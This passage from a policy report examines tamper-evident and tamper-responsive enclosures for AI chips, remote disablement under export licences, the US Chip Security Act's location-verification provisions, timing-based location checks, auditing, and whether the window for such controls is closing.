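These replies answer the worry about spying better than the worry about kill switches, because an operating licence is meant to let someone other than the owner stop the chip. According to Ansari, the RAND version would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expired, and RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to processor features. But Intel's customers pay to unlock extra features, while an export licence could take away performance that the owner had already paid for.

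A tamper-evident enclosure largely avoids Reber's objection because a metal box with seals receives no commands and cannot stop the chip. A tamper-responsive enclosure is harder to defend. Even if nobody could trigger it remotely, it would contain a device that destroys the owner's property, and customers would have to trust that the device reacts only to tampering.

China has also treated security features in American chips as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. An American enclosure with sensors and a transmitter would probably raise even more suspicion than the tracking proposal did.

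Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. Whoever could switch off another country's AI chips would have leverage that many states would find unacceptable, and he rates such a system as politically speculative. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip might help, but he reports that nobody has worked out the details.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

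The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, is the American legislation most likely to affect enclosures soon. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks on advanced chips.

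The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a congressional press release, says the Commerce Department would have to put location verification in place. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill would not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. It also says existing security practices could satisfy the bill, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some rules if they harmed American competitiveness.

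By November the bill was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland reports that exported AI chips would need either location tracking or an inventory monitoring system, which suggests that companies could choose between them.

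For the bill to become law, Congress must still pass the defence package, as it has every year for half a century, and the president must sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%.

None of these news reports mentions a requirement for a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure. The text introduced in 2025 would have required companies to report attempts to tamper with their chips and the government to study ways to prevent tampering. Asianet Newsable says the committee's version kept a study of further safeguards against misuse and theft. Such a study could recommend enclosures but would not itself get them installed in data centres.

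Even so, location checks could create demand for physical protection. Transformer describes a method in which a server at a known place messages the chip, which replies with a signed statement of its identity. The server times the reply. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in five milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 750 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years.

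This check locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. A smuggler who extracted the key in Malaysia could leave it there in a cheap computer, send the chip to China and keep passing the check. A tamper-responsive enclosure would prevent this by erasing the key when it detected tampering.

The industry's position on tracking has started to shift. Eastland reports that a group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for US government audits. Nvidia made this concession under pressure from Congress, and it does not commit the company to any physical protection. But the location records could help build the register that seal inspectors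 would need.

### Who would build and audit it?

An enclosure for American export controls mainly has to satisfy the American government. CNAS wants an executive order to set up a working group led by NIST, with staff from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. CNAS also wants American diplomats to negotiate common standards with allies in the chip supply chain, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

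The same arrangement would be a poor start for a treaty with China, which would have good reason to distrust an enclosure that American intelligence agencies had helped specify. Petrie and Aarne call for standards that would let one party assess another's design. Until such standards exist, each government would have to examine every enclosure itself.

Auditors would also need to know what data leaves the building. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers before a chip can receive its authorisation. That is tiny compared with a model, but it may worry the operator of a data centre that has no outside connections, because it is hard to check whether random-looking numbers contain hidden data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. This would work only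 for designs in which the chip doesn't have to send anything out.

### Is time running out?

Supporters argue that governments should begin now because few places can make advanced chips. Ansari reports that in 2023 there were fewer than two dozen factories for chips in the most advanced classes, and that three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated production. According to CNAS, a small number of allied countries could therefore ensure that every leading chip included the protections. If more countries learned to make such chips, each could leave the protections out. Ansari thinks this opportunity may last about as long as the research and deployment would take.

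The concern is reasonable, but nobody can predict with much confidence when the opportunity will end. The concern also applies more to built-in protection than to a retrofit, which depends on access to data centres and could in principle cover chips from any factory.

Enclosures could still be useful if they missed the 2027 goal. If the first protected generation came out in 2030, Epoch AI's figures suggest that unprotected chips would fall out of use in frontier development by about 2033 or 2034. The delay would matter most if dangerous AI systems arrived before then.

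IFP, an American think tank, says that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could in theory verify some claims about AI development. But it describes these methods as extremely computationally demanding for AI, despite continuing progress, so waiting for better software is not an obvious alternative to enclosures.

Changes in how models are trained could also make enclosures less useful by the time they are ready. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than DeepSeek's V3, but if the method worked at V3's size, a developer could train on scattered accelerators that no inspector had sealed.

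CNAS would deal with the uncertainty by requiring the security features early, even if governments did not use them at once, so that they could respond quickly to a new danger without waiting years for new chips. This makes sense for regulators, but Nvidia and China object largely to this kind of dormant control, because the owner has to trust whoever may later activate it. Seals would give a government fewer options in an emergency, but an owner could accept them without giving anyone the power to stop its machines.
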